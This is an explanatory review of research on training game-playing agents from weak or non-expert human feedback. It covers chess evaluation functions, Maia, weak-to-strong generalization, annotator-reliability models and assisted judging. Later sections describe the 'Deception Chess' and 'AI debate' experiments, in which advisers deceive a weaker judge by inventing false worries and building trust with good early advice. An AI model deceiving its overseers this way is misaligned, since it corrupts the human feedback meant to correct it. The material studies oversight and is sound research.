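The hand-set function beat all four learned functions at both depths, with an average score of 62% at two plies and 70% at four. It uses the same features as the learned functions, so training on people's moves failed to find better weights that existed. Wirth and Fürnkranz later got the same result with grandmasters' annotations, so the weakness of the players can't fully explain it.

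### What search supplied

The functions also played on FICS, a free internet chess server, against people and other programs. One version searched one ply, and the other searched as deeply as the time limit allowed. Each played about 1,000 blitz games, with a few minutes per player, and about 500 longer ones.

| Trained on players rated | 1 ply, blitz | 1 ply, longer games | Full search, blitz | Full search, longer games |
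|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1088 | 1348 | 1839 | 2003 |
| 1200 | 1143 | 1383 | 1874 | 2075 |
| 1400 | 1122 | 1397 | 1891 | 2043 |
| 1600 | 1105 | 1398 | 1898 | 2029 |

Deeper search raised every function's rating by 631 to 793 points. Within any column, changing the training group changed the rating by at most 72 points, and the 1200 function had the best average.

One would expect this if players rated 1000 lose mostly because they leave pieces where the opponent can take them. Search removes these errors from all four programs equally, leaving only the evaluation function's judgement of the positions that the search reaches. The four groups differed little in that judgement.

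A rating measures results against the other players in the same pool, and its scale depends on that pool. The 1000 function at one ply was rated 1088 in blitz and 1348 in longer games on the same server. The ratings of the players in the database came from a different pool, and TSCP's published rating of about 1700 came from lists that contain only computers. Ratings within a column of the table can be compared with each other but not with the players' own ratings, so the table does not show that a program trained on beginners became 839 points stronger than they were.

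### Sound knowledge or a simple function?

These results could mean that weak players' choices contain much sound knowledge. On this reading, beginners and club players mostly agree about which quiet positions are good, and the 600-point gap comes from calculation. A developer could then collect strategic comparisons from beginners and leave the tactics to search.

Alternatively, the evaluation function may have been too simple to express what club players know. TSCP has a single weight for open files, which applies in every position. Suppose that beginners like any open file, while club players like one only if their rooks can reach it first. The function can't represent that condition, so the two groups' weights would differ only slightly, and most of the difference in their understanding would be lost.

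Functions of this form can differ by well over 100 rating points, since the hand-set weights scored 78 against the 1000 function at four plies, but that result doesn't show that any weights could reproduce a 600-point gap. Paulsen and Fürnkranz conclude that changing an evaluation function brings small gains, and that even deliberately trying to build a weak but sensible one does little harm.

The choice of features also matters. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) describes many simple evaluators, each with ten yes-or-no features and one weight per feature. The paper tests whether each evaluator scores the continuation starting with the best move of Stockfish, a top engine, above a weaker alternative from the same position. Feature sets that generalised better agreed with Stockfish more often (correlation 0.66). A linear function with better features than TSCP's might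 therefore have shown a larger difference between beginners and club players.

A fair test would train a flexible model, such as a neural network, on the same number of positions from each group, then compare the models in quiet positions where a deep search finds no tactical difference between the moves. It would check the models' preferred moves by playing on from them. If the beginners' model still did about as well as the club players', beginners' choices would contain most of what club players know about such positions. If it did much worse, TSCP's function was too simple to show the difference. No published experiment seems to have done exactly this, but two groups of researchers have trained flexible models on players of different strengths.

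### What happens when many weak players vote

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained neural networks on games from Lichess, a free chess site. Each network was trained only on games by players rated below a limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500. It received the moves as text, without a board or the rules, and learned to predict how the text continues.

Such a network gives every move a probability that roughly matches how often people play it. A setting called *temperature* determines how it uses these probabilities to pick a move. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move about as often as people do. Close to 0, it almost always plays the most popular move, which amounts to a majority vote.

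At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players below 1000 and below 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The network trained on players below 1500 did not surpass its data. The three networks were similar in strength even though their groups' upper limits ranged from 1000 to 1500, just as Paulsen and Fürnkranz's groups had produced similar evaluation functions. These networks were far more flexible than TSCP and used no separate search, so differences between groups can shrink even when the learned function isn't simple.

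The ratings are also easier to interpret. Zhang and colleagues measured their networks against versions of Stockfish with ratings from Lichess games, so the players and the networks were on roughly the same scale.

Voting works when people make different mistakes. Suppose that 40% of players find the right move and the other 60% are spread over six bad moves, 10% each. The most popular move is right, though most players are wrong. But if 60% of players choose the natural-looking but losing king move to h8 and 30% choose the correct pawn move, voting makes things worse. A network that copies people plays the losing move 60% of the time, and one that always picks the most popular move plays it every time.

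Lowering the temperature of the network trained on players rated below 1000 raised its agreement with Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Its average chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points per decision, and most of that gain came from a small share of positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious blunder, and that different players blunder at different moments.

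Zhang and colleagues think the 1500 network failed to surpass its data because its players' choices varied less, leaving fewer individual errors for the vote to remove. They say the effect removes errors and is not evidence of new ideas. A Lichess rating of 1500 is also modest, since every new player starts there. The experiment is good evidence that a crowd of beginners can match the judgement of a better amateur, but no evidence that it can match an expert's.

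### Models of players at one rating

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine neural networks that predict which move a human chess player will make. Each network was trained on players at a different rating level, from 1100 to 1900. Its accuracy is highest for players near that level and falls smoothly as their ratings move away from it.

Players of different strengths choose differently, in ways a flexible model can learn, which counts against the idea that beginners and club players have nearly identical preferences. But the differences aren't enormous. Even the network trained on players rated 1900 predicted 46% of the moves of players rated 1100, as high as the best result of any version of Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero on players of any level. These figures don't isolate strategic judgement, because many of the shared moves may be obvious, such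 as recapturing a piece, and many of the differences may be tactical errors.

Adding search made Maia worse at predicting people's moves. This supports the idea that search had removed much of what distinguished Paulsen and Fürnkranz's groups. A program that looks ahead rejects moves that people play because they missed the opponent's reply.

With nine separate networks, predictions can jump from one rating level to the next for no good reason. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced them with a single model for all levels and tested how consistent its predictions were across levels. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) presents Allie, another model trained on human games, which also predicts how long players think and when they resign.

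These models could make much better simulated reviewers than a program that reverses correct answers at random. If 70% of players at some rating choose the same losing move, a Maia network trained near that rating should give the move a high probability, and a developer could test how such preferences affect a reward model. But Maia predicts moves from timed games, not judgements made in a review. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025), which uses Maia as its baseline, points out that Maia does not explicitly model the thinking behind a move.

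### Where beginners err together

The learned weights suggest that weaker players share a few misjudgements. Paulsen and Fürnkranz say that weaker players typically overrate the rule of avoiding doubled pawns, and the functions learned from these players do penalise doubled pawns heavily. Weaker players may also undervalue open files for their rooks and trade bishops for knights too readily. These are only hints, because the weights could reflect which positions weaker players reach rather than what they believe.

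Sound sacrifices are a more serious problem in theory. A player who sacrifices gives up material now for a later advantage, such as an attack on the king. A beginner who counts pieces sees the loss at once but may never see the return. Most beginners would then prefer the wrong move for the same reason, so collecting more answers from them would not correct the error.

No published measurement seems to exist of how often beginners reject sound sacrifices, but they don't reject all of them. One puzzle solved by a queen sacrifice is rated only 695, among the easiest in a collection used to test language models. Black's queen takes a rook on c1 with check, White's bishop recaptures, and Black's remaining rook delivers checkmate on e1. The sequence is only three plies long, so a beginner can check every step.

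The risk is therefore greatest when the reviewer cannot calculate what a sacrifice will gain, for example when a player gives up a rook for a knight and long-term control of the centre.

### What a strong model learns from a weak one

An agent stronger than its reviewers might still learn what they mean without copying their mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using language models in place of people. One of their tests used Lichess chess puzzles, in which the model has to give the best move.

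1. They trained a small model on 50,000 puzzles with correct solutions.
2. The small model gave its answers to another 50,000 puzzles, including its mistakes.
3. They trained a larger model on those answers.
4. For comparison, they trained an identical large model on correct solutions.
5. They tested all three models on 5,000 new puzzles.

They report the *performance gap recovered*, the share of the distance between the small model and the large model's best result that the weak answers were enough to cover:

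$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{student trained on correct answers} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

For example, suppose the small model solves 30% of the puzzles, and the large model solves 80% after training on correct solutions but 50% after training on the small model's answers. The large model has then recovered 20 of the 50 percentage points, or 40% of the gap.

The large model recovered more than 40% of the gap in some cases when the two models were close in size, but almost nothing with the smallest teachers. For a given teacher, larger students also recovered a smaller share of the gap, whereas in language tasks they recovered a larger share. In some cases, a large model taught by a much smaller one solved fewer puzzles than the same model did without any puzzle training. This is a warning for human feedback, because answers from a much weaker teacher can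 make a strong model worse.

Results improved when training was split into smaller steps, a method called *bootstrapping*. The small model was used to train a slightly larger one, which was used to train a larger one still, and so on up to the largest. Accuracy kept rising with the size of the final model, whereas it had levelled off with direct training. The equivalent for human reviewers would be to pass their judgement up a chain of increasingly strong agents, starting with one only slightly stronger than they are.

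Burns and colleagues also trained reward models on comparisons of chatbot answers, a method closer to the one used for game agents. In those tests, the larger models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

### Later work on weak teachers

A student can outperform its teacher only by disagreeing with it where the teacher is wrong. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves a version of this for models that predict numbers. Under its assumptions, the student's error is smaller than the teacher's by at least as much as the student's answers differ from the teacher's.

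*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) describes how a student model with 60% accuracy can learn from a teacher with 70% accuracy and reach 75% if the two know different things. The experiments covered language tasks, but the idea fits chess. A self-play agent that calculates well but misjudges one type of position might learn more from a weak player who understands that type than from a stronger player who also misjudges it.

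Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, filtered the weak teacher's answers before training the student on them. A small network predicted from the teacher's internal activity whether each answer was correct, and the student learned only from the answers rated most reliable. In chess puzzles, 95% of the answers that passed the filter were correct. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report that students trained this way did about as well as students trained on correct solutions, a far better result than Burns and colleagues got with unfiltered answers.

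The filter has to be trained on puzzles with known solutions, and the chess filter's accuracy was measured on puzzles of the same kind. None of the models could solve any puzzles in the researchers' test before training, so the experiment shows that weak answers can teach a beginner model, but not that they can correct an agent that already plays better than its teacher. The filter also can't be applied directly to people, because it needs access to the inner workings of a neural network.

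### Why a weak model is not a weak player

Burns and colleagues list two important differences between their experiments and human supervision. One is that a strong model may imitate a person's mistakes much more easily than a small model's. In their tests, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors, which helped them surpass it. The chess games in the language models' training data were all by players rated 1800 or above, so the data contained relatively few beginners' mistakes. An agent trained on games at all levels might readily copy those mistakes. Maia shows that a network can learn to predict the moves of players at a given level, including their errors.

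The other difference is that the students had already been trained on many games by strong players before they were trained on the small model's answers. Those weak answers may only have drawn out knowledge that the students already had in a convenient form. An agent trained by self-play has not been trained on anyone's explanations or demonstrations of superhuman chess, so its best knowledge may be harder to draw out.

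The weak teacher model had also learned from correct solutions, and its errors came from its small size, whereas a club player's errors come partly from applying rules too rigidly, such as avoiding doubled pawns. The puzzles are mostly tactical, so they provide little evidence about strategic judgement. Burns and colleagues suggest checking whether the results hold when schoolchildren are the supervisors, which would address several of these doubts.

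### Where grandmasters reach their limit

Replacing weak reviewers with experts does not remove the problem if the agent is stronger than the experts. The best-known example is move 37 of the second game between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) recall in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* that the move completely surprised both the commentators and Lee. AlphaGo won the game, and players now admire the move. Their surprise does not show that they disapproved, but a professional asked to compare the move immediately with a conventional one would probably have preferred the conventional one.

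Schut and colleagues tested something similar in chess. They searched AlphaZero's network for patterns that appear more in its own games than in human games, then chose positions in which those patterns determine its move. Four grandmasters, three of them rated 2700 or higher, solved a first set of positions, studied AlphaZero's answers and calculations, and then solved a new set.

A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The four grandmasters scored 0%, 33%, 25% and 38% before studying AlphaZero's answers, and 42%, 58%, 42% and 44% afterwards. Together they matched its move in 13 of 52 positions before and 24 of 52 after. The numbers are small, and the last player's improvement was only one extra position. No comparison group solved both sets without seeing the answers, so some of the gain could come from practice or easier positions.

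In one position, AlphaZero moved a bishop to g5, provoking Black to advance a pawn to h6, and then retreated the bishop to e3. The grandmaster missed this detour and put the bishop on e3 immediately, the natural developing move. The detour matters because in one critical line White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight and simply continues developing. White stands better in that line because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king weak, and would be lost if the pawn had not advanced. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the bishop move clever.

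Before seeing the line, the grandmaster would have preferred the weaker move, and other grandmasters might well have agreed, since the choice follows principles that strong players share. Schut and colleagues note that people tend to put king safety and material first, while AlphaZero often puts more weight on space and active pieces.

A grandmaster who disagrees with AlphaZero isn't always wrong. Grandmasters choose moves that are hard for another person to answer, or simplify a winning position to reduce the risk of a mistake. AlphaZero assumes perfect play and gives no weight to how long a win takes. The two may therefore judge moves by different criteria, so a developer should tell reviewers whether "better" means better against a perfect opponent or against the opponents the agent will face. AlphaZero's choice can also be wrong, since cyclic attacks have exposed errors in KataGo, another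 program trained by self-play.

Studying the answers did not always help. In one position from the second set, AlphaZero advanced a pawn to a4 while behind in material. The grandmaster considered the move but rejected it because Black could reply by moving a rook to c5 and try to keep the extra material. AlphaZero calculated further, treated the rook as misplaced on c5, and kept pushing the pawn to weaken Black's position.

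## Can non-expert comparisons be made more reliable?

The simplest remedy for unreliable answers is to ask several people and take the majority. Suppose five people compare the same two moves, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which has a probability of

$$\binom{5}{3}(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + \binom{5}{4}(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 \approx 0.84$$

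On some kinds of position, such as sacrifices that pay off slowly, each person may be right only 40% of the time. By the same calculation, the majority would then be right only 32% of the time, so voting makes the answers less accurate, and adding more people reduces accuracy further.

| Each person is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 25 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | Over 99% |
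| 70% | 84% | 98% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |

Real reviewers will probably face a mixture of positions, some that they usually judge correctly and some that they usually get wrong. If they are right 80% of the time on three quarters of positions and 40% of the time on the rest, their average is 70%. A majority of five is then right 79% of the time, compared with 84% if each reviewer were right 70% of the time on every position. A majority of 25 does no better than a majority of five. With hundreds of reviewers, the figure falls to 75%, because the majority is right on nearly all of the easier positions and wrong on nearly all of the others.

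Voting also uses five answers on one pair. A reward model already averages over answers about similar positions, so a developer with 5,000 answers may do better by covering 5,000 different pairs. Repeated answers are more useful for measuring how reliable each person is.

### Estimating each person's reliability

Giving every reviewer an equal vote wastes information if some are much better than others. When errors are independent, the best weight for someone who is right with probability *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A reviewer who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the first should outweigh five of the second who all disagree with her. Someone who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and someone who is right less often gets a negative weight, which means their answer counts as a vote for the other option.

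The developer can measure *p* with test questions that have known answers, but pinning down an accuracy of 70% to within ten points takes about 80 of them. The alternative is to estimate it from how often people agree. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic method in 1979. In outline, it works like this:

1. The program takes the majority answer to each question as provisionally right.
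2. It estimates each person's accuracy from how often she gives that answer.
3. It counts the votes again, using the new weights.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Fitting a reward model at the same time removes the need for people to answer the same questions, since the model predicts an answer to every question. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, describe two ways of adding reliability to the Bradley–Terry formula. If Δ is the difference between the scores of options A and B, the probability that person *k* prefers A is either

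$$q_k\,\sigma(\Delta) + (1 - q_k)\,\sigma(-\Delta) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sigma(\alpha_k \Delta)$$

In the first version, person *k* reverses her answer with probability 1 − *q*ₖ on every pair. If *q*ₖ is 0.9, she gets at least 10% of pairs wrong, however large the gap is. In the second version, a small positive αₖ means she often misjudges close pairs but is almost always right when the gap is large.

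Neither formula describes a beginner who rejects sound sacrifices. She errs only in certain positions, but in those she chooses the worse option nearly every time, even when it is much worse.

### Trusting, ignoring or inverting a reviewer

Hosseini and colleagues use the second formula and let αₖ, the trust in person *k*, become negative. Their program learns the trust values and the reward model together. At the start, the reward model scores every clip at zero and everyone has equal trust, so the first updates follow the majority. Once the scores differ, trust rises for people whose answers agree with the scores, moves towards zero for people whose answers are unrelated to them, and becomes negative for people who consistently contradict them. A negative trust value reverses a person's answers, which makes those answers useful.

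The comparisons alone cannot show which group is right. Multiplying all the scores and all the trust values by −1 leaves every predicted probability unchanged, because

$$\sigma(\alpha_k \Delta) = \sigma\big((-\alpha_k)(-\Delta)\big)$$

Three good reviewers and one who gets everything backwards produce the same data as one good reviewer and three who get everything backwards. The only way to tell the two cases apart is to assume that most reviewers are reliable.

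Hosseini and colleagues tested this with simulated annotators. The program learned the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable annotators and one reversed, and the wrong direction in all 200 runs with one reliable and three reversed. They also tried every mixture of reliable, random and reversed annotators in a group of ten. The program was right in about 99% of runs when the reliable annotators outnumbered the reversed ones, and close to chance when the numbers were equal. The starting scores must be small but need not be zero. With modest random starting scores, the program still succeeded in at least 92% of runs for every mixture in which reliable annotators had the majority. With large starting scores, it succeeded in only 36% of runs with three reliable annotators and one reversed.

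The new method produced large gains in simulated robot tasks. In one, a robot arm had to sweep an object into a target, and one annotator in four gave reversed answers. The agent trained with the new method succeeded about 85% of the time, while an agent trained with a method that weighted all annotators equally hardly ever succeeded. In a walking task with 500 comparisons from five annotators, replacing a random annotator with a reversed one raised the score from 263 to 533, because a program can correct reversed answers, but random ones carry no information.

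However, people who try to answer honestly are unlikely to be wrong about everything. A more realistic group might contain four club players and a master who agree about 90% of positions. In the other 10%, the club players all reject slow sacrifices that the master would play. The program gives each person a single trust value. The club players' answers fit the scores almost everywhere, so the program gives them high trust values and learns the wrong order for the sacrifices. The master's answers fit the scores least well, so the program lowers her trust value because of the answers that only she got right.

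Hosseini and colleagues suggest letting trust depend on the situation and using an outside reference to fix the direction of the scores. In a game, that reference could be a set of positions that search has settled, or a sample of judgments that a developer has checked by continuing the game after each of the two moves.

### When people apply different standards

Reviewers may also disagree because they want different things. One person may prefer a running robot that never stumbles, while another prefers a faster one. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a reward model that has four parts, each of which can learn a different standard. Another part of the network, the router, sets how much each of the four contributes to the score for each clip. The paper calls the four parts "experts", but they are pieces of a neural network, not people.

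Real people made the comparisons, most of which came from the *Uni-RLHF* collection. The agents learned from fixed sets of recorded behaviour, and the team measured the agents' performance by the tasks' own scores. The table shows the average score for each group of tasks.

| Tasks | People who gave comparisons | Scores each step alone | Scores each step alone, filters doubtful answers | One model of whole clips | PrefMoE |
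|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six running and hopping tasks (score) | 100 | 60.7 | 67.3 | 77.4 | 84.3 |
| Two mazes (score) | 100 | 25.6 | 30.8 | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| Five robot-arm tasks (success rate, %) | 10 | 62.7 | 62.5 | 73.4 | 74.6 |

The fairest comparison is between PrefMoE and the single model of whole clips, because that model is PrefMoE with only one part. PrefMoE's advantage over it is six to seven points with 100 annotators and about one point with ten. Many of PrefMoE's larger gains over the other two methods come from modeling whole clips.

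Yuan and colleagues also varied how many people supplied a fixed number of comparisons. As the group grew from 10 to 100, agents trained with the single model did much worse, while PrefMoE's results barely changed. Recruiting more people can therefore hurt an ordinary reward model even when the amount of data stays the same. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to differing standards, but a larger group might also include more careless people, whose answers would conflict too.

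The router receives only the clip, not the identity of the person who judged it, so PrefMoE cannot learn to discount a particular person's judgements. It also cannot distinguish a legitimate standard from a common mistake, so if most people misjudge one type of clip, part of the network can specialise in reproducing that misjudgement. None of the tasks was a competitive game.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, Xue, An and colleagues (2023) describe a method that also works without information about who gave each answer. It limits how far contradictory answers can move the scores, then combines several reward models, giving more weight to the more confident ones. They report that agents trained this way perform nearly as well as agents trained with a perfect annotator. But all 100 annotators for each task were programs that calculated their answers from the true reward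 and reversed them at rates of up to 20%. Such errors are much easier to average out than a mistaken belief shared by most club players.

### Turning moment-to-moment ratings into votes

*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) tested voting with feedback from real people, including in a game with an opponent. It used ratings that *GUIDE* (2024) had collected from 50 adults with no previous knowledge of the tasks. Each person watched an agent learn and continuously rated its behaviour on a scale from −1 to 1, for five minutes in a bowling game and ten minutes in each of two others. In Find Treasure, the agent searches a map for a chest. In Hide and Seek 1v1, the agent has to chase and catch an opponent, the hider, as quickly as possible, according to the instructions in *CREW* (2024).

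People's standards seem to change during a session. They may reward an agent early on just for exploring, then mark it down for the same behaviour once they expect it to reach the goal. Ji and Chen therefore compare only ratings given close together:

1. The program takes ten consecutive ratings, which cover five seconds, and forms all 45 possible pairs.
2. In each pair, the clip with the higher rating wins. If the ratings differ by less than 5% of the full scale, the pair is a tie.
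3. The program fits a separate Bradley–Terry reward model to each person's pairs.
4. All 50 reward models vote on every pair, and the average vote becomes the new label. If 40 models prefer clip A and 10 prefer clip B, the label for A is 0.8.
5. The program fits a final reward model to these labels, and the agent continues training with it after the people have left.

Ji and Chen first trained each agent on one person's comparisons, without the vote. This beat the original method in all three games when they used only the 15 people who had scored highest on cognitive tests. The original method predicts the ratings directly. With all 50 people, training without the vote did slightly worse than the original method in Find Treasure. Adding the vote gave the best results with either group. In Find Treasure and Hide and Seek, agents trained with the vote also outperformed agents trained with a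 hand-written reward for exploring and for getting closer to the target.

The version with voting draws on 50 times as many people as the version without it, so some improvement is unsurprising. But in the two harder games, voting also beat a better baseline, a single reward model trained on everyone's data together. Recording the share of votes worked better than recording only which clip won, probably because a label of 0.52 has little effect on the reward model, while recording only the winner gives a narrow majority as much weight as a unanimous vote.

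This is encouraging evidence for non-experts, but the task is easy to judge, since anyone can see whether a chaser is getting closer to the hider. When people were divided into three groups by test score, each group contributed to the winning votes almost exactly in proportion to its size. People with lower scores therefore agreed with the consensus about as often as the others, but the consensus may still have been wrong. The tests also measured general cognitive skills rather than expertise in a game.

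### Asking about the decisions that matter

A developer can also get more useful feedback from unreliable people by choosing better questions. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) combines question selection with estimates of each trainer's reliability. The trainers judge single actions as right or wrong instead of comparing two options. If a trainer's judgments are accurate 90% of the time, her approval multiplies an action's weight in the policy by 0.9/0.1, or nine. The factor is 1.5 for a trainer with 60% accuracy and 0.43 for one with 30% accuracy, whose approval therefore makes the action less likely.

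After each game, the program estimates how likely each of the agent's actions was to be the best available, then asks only about the actions with the most uncertain estimates. The experiment used four simulated trainers, with accuracies of 90%, 80%, 60% and 30%. The table's first three rows measure how quickly the agent learned, and the last shows the percentage of time that a simulated diabetic adult's blood sugar stayed in the healthy range.

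| Task | No feedback | Feedback on random actions | Feedback on uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man on a 5×5 grid | 547 | 632 | 661 |
| Taxi | 201 | 209 | 210 |
| Frozen Lake, most constrained map | 0 | 19 | 26 |
| Blood sugar control | 61% | 80% | 89% |

Most of the benefit came from having feedback at all. Choosing which questions to ask helped more in tasks where few routes lead to success, and made almost no difference in Taxi, where many routes do. The small Pac-Man game has a ghost to avoid, the closest thing to an opponent in any of these tasks.

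The method handled mostly wrong feedback much better than the one Hosseini and colleagues tested. In the Pac-Man game, agents that estimated reliability still learned well when only 20% of the feedback was right. This is probably because the estimates start from a policy that has also learned from the game's own reward, which gives the program evidence about good actions that is independent of the trainers. A crowd with a shared error needs this kind of evidence. It would be weaker in chess, where one result reflects forty moves. The simulated trainers also made random errors, not shared misjudgements about one type of position.

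Asking about uncertain decisions has a more serious drawback for a strong agent, because the agent may be confidently wrong. KataGo predicted that it would probably win even after its ring of stones was lost, so a program that selects uncertain decisions would have been unlikely to select those positions. Developers should therefore reserve some questions for decisions that reviewers choose themselves after a loss.

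### Dividing the questions between experts and non-experts

A person can be reliable about one part of a game and unreliable about another. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, point out that standard methods treat all answers as equally reliable. They extended an existing benchmark so that researchers can test ways of choosing both the question and the person to ask. Their experiments used simulated expertise, and according to Hosseini and colleagues, the methods were given each teacher's areas of expertise instead of estimating them from answers.

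*Expertise Trees Resolve Knowledge Limitations in Collective Decision-Making* (2023) presents a method that divides situations into groups and learns from the results of past decisions how to use each adviser's advice in each group. In chess, the groups might be endgames, attacks on the king and long-term sacrifices.

Measuring accuracy separately for five reviewers on ten types of position, at 80 test questions per estimate, would take 4,000 answers, not far short of the 5,500 comparisons that Christiano and colleagues collected to train an agent on one Atari game. Estimating how accurate club players are as a group on each type would take only 800. A group estimate hides differences between individuals, but it can detect shared misjudgements, which are the main concern.

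Sending only the difficult pairs to experts could improve accuracy substantially. Suppose non-experts compare 1,000 pairs. For 800 of them, the answer depends on consequences that people can see, and non-experts are right 90% of the time. For the other 200, it depends on long-term prospects, and they are right 40% of the time. Their overall accuracy is 80%. Sending those 200 pairs to experts who are right 85% of the time raises it to 89%.

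The developer still has to recognise the difficult pairs, and can find some of them by looking for disagreement between non-experts. If each person is right 40% of the time, five people answer unanimously in only 9% of cases, so the developer would notice most of these pairs. But if each is right only 10% of the time, they are unanimous in 59% of cases, as often as people who are right 90% of the time. Experts should therefore also check a random sample of the unanimous answers.

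Non-experts can also be asked easier questions. They can answer "Did Black lose a piece in this clip?" far more reliably than "Who stands better?" In chess, a search program can usually answer the first question, so asking people such questions helps most in games where no program can detect the event reliably. An expert should decide which events count as good play, so that reviewers don't teach the agent a bad habit, as the Atari reviewers did by valuing hits over points.

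The methods for combining answers have had very different tests:

| Study | Who gave the feedback | Tasks | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and colleagues | Simulated annotators | Robot control | None |
| Yuan and colleagues | Up to 100 real people | Robot control and mazes | None |
| Xue and colleagues | 100 simulated annotators per task | Robot control | None |
| Ji and Chen | 50 real people | Bowling, treasure hunt, hide-and-seek | The hider in one task |
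| Erskine and colleagues | Four simulated trainers | Small grid games, blood sugar control | A ghost in one task |

### Giving the judge some help

A non-expert may also judge better with help from an engine or a stronger player. In the running example, a club player might prefer the king move to h8 because it looks safe. If an engine shows her the line in which White pushes a pawn to f5 and traps the rook, she can play through it on a board and see the loss. She doesn't have to find the line herself, only check whether Black had a better reply. If she saw only an engine score of −4, she would lean towards the same answer but have nothing to check.

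An engine's line of moves helps less when the issue is strategic, because after fifteen moves the reviewer may face another quiet position that she understands no better than the first. A written explanation can give the point of the plan, such as the weak pawn on h6 in the grandmaster's position from AlphaZero, but a weak player may find a wrong explanation just as convincing.

Conflicting advice gives a non-expert something to compare. *Playing Chess With the Devil* recounts that in freestyle chess, where people could use programs during a game, they contributed partly by choosing between moves when the programs disagreed. The post also poses a puzzle about a program that plays perfectly except in one position. That flaw would be very hard to detect from the program's record, because a player could consult it for years without reaching that position.

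*Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes a game in which a weaker player, Alex, had three stronger advisers, two of whom were secretly trying to make Alex lose. Very roughly, Alex played at a rating of 800 to 900 and the advisers at 1500 to 1600. The opponent was a chess program that Zane, the honest adviser, estimated at about 1200 to 1300. The four discussed the moves online for about two and a half hours.

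Alex won, but afterwards was 70% confident that one of the dishonest advisers was the honest one. Alex was also partly lucky. On move 21, Zane recommended an active queen move. A dishonest adviser invented a worry that the queen might get trapped, and Alex chose a quieter move. Engine analysis later showed that the worry was justified and the quieter move was best. On move 30, Zane suggested a sacrifice to reach a simpler endgame he believed was winning, but Alex rejected it because it looked suspicious.

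Alex found judging the suggestions much easier than thinking of moves, and recognised good moves that Alex would not have thought of alone. This supports the general case for comparisons, but one game is very weak evidence. As *Deception Chess* acknowledges, the dishonest advisers gave mostly good advice in the first half to gain Alex's trust, and the program blundered before they could do much damage. In the only other game Zane organised, a newcomer to chess with much stronger advisers lost, though confusion over notation and a shortage of time contributed.

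In another informal test, *AI debate*, club-level players read an argument between a truthful adviser and a deceptive one, decide which is which, and choose a move without using an engine. This is closer to a reviewer's task because the player judges a single position instead of playing out a game. But answers that volunteers post online can't provide a reliable success rate, especially when no comparable group sees the same positions without the debate.

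### Better judgement or borrowed judgement?

A reviewer who always follows an engine's advice will be as accurate as the engine, but her answers add nothing, because the developer could train the agent directly on the engine's choices. She contributes only when she notices that the advice is wrong.

Suppose that an adviser is right about 90% of pairs. The reviewer accepts 95% of the right advice and rejects 20% of the wrong advice, so the share of her answers that are right is

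$$0.90 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.20 = 0.875$$

With help, the non-expert may be far more accurate than she was alone, but she is still slightly worse than the adviser. To match the adviser, she would have to reject 45% of its wrong advice. This becomes harder as the adviser improves, because even a small tendency to reject good advice adds more errors than she can remove by catching the adviser's rare mistakes.

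An experiment that gives reviewers advice should include some that the researchers know to be wrong, and report separately how often reviewers accept it. Reviewers should answer once before seeing the advice and once after, to show which answers changed. They should also judge new positions without help, as the grandmasters did after studying AlphaZero's lines. If they improve more on these positions than a group that had no help, they have learned something, whereas higher accuracy only while the advice is on the screen could come from copying it.

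If reviewers get help from the agent they are judging, its blind spots can also distort their feedback. A reviewer who doubts that KataGo's ring of stones is safe might change her mind after seeing KataGo's own evaluation, and her agreement would then be used to train the reward model as if it were independent support for the error. It would be better to show her lines of play from a different engine or from the attacker that exposed the weakness.
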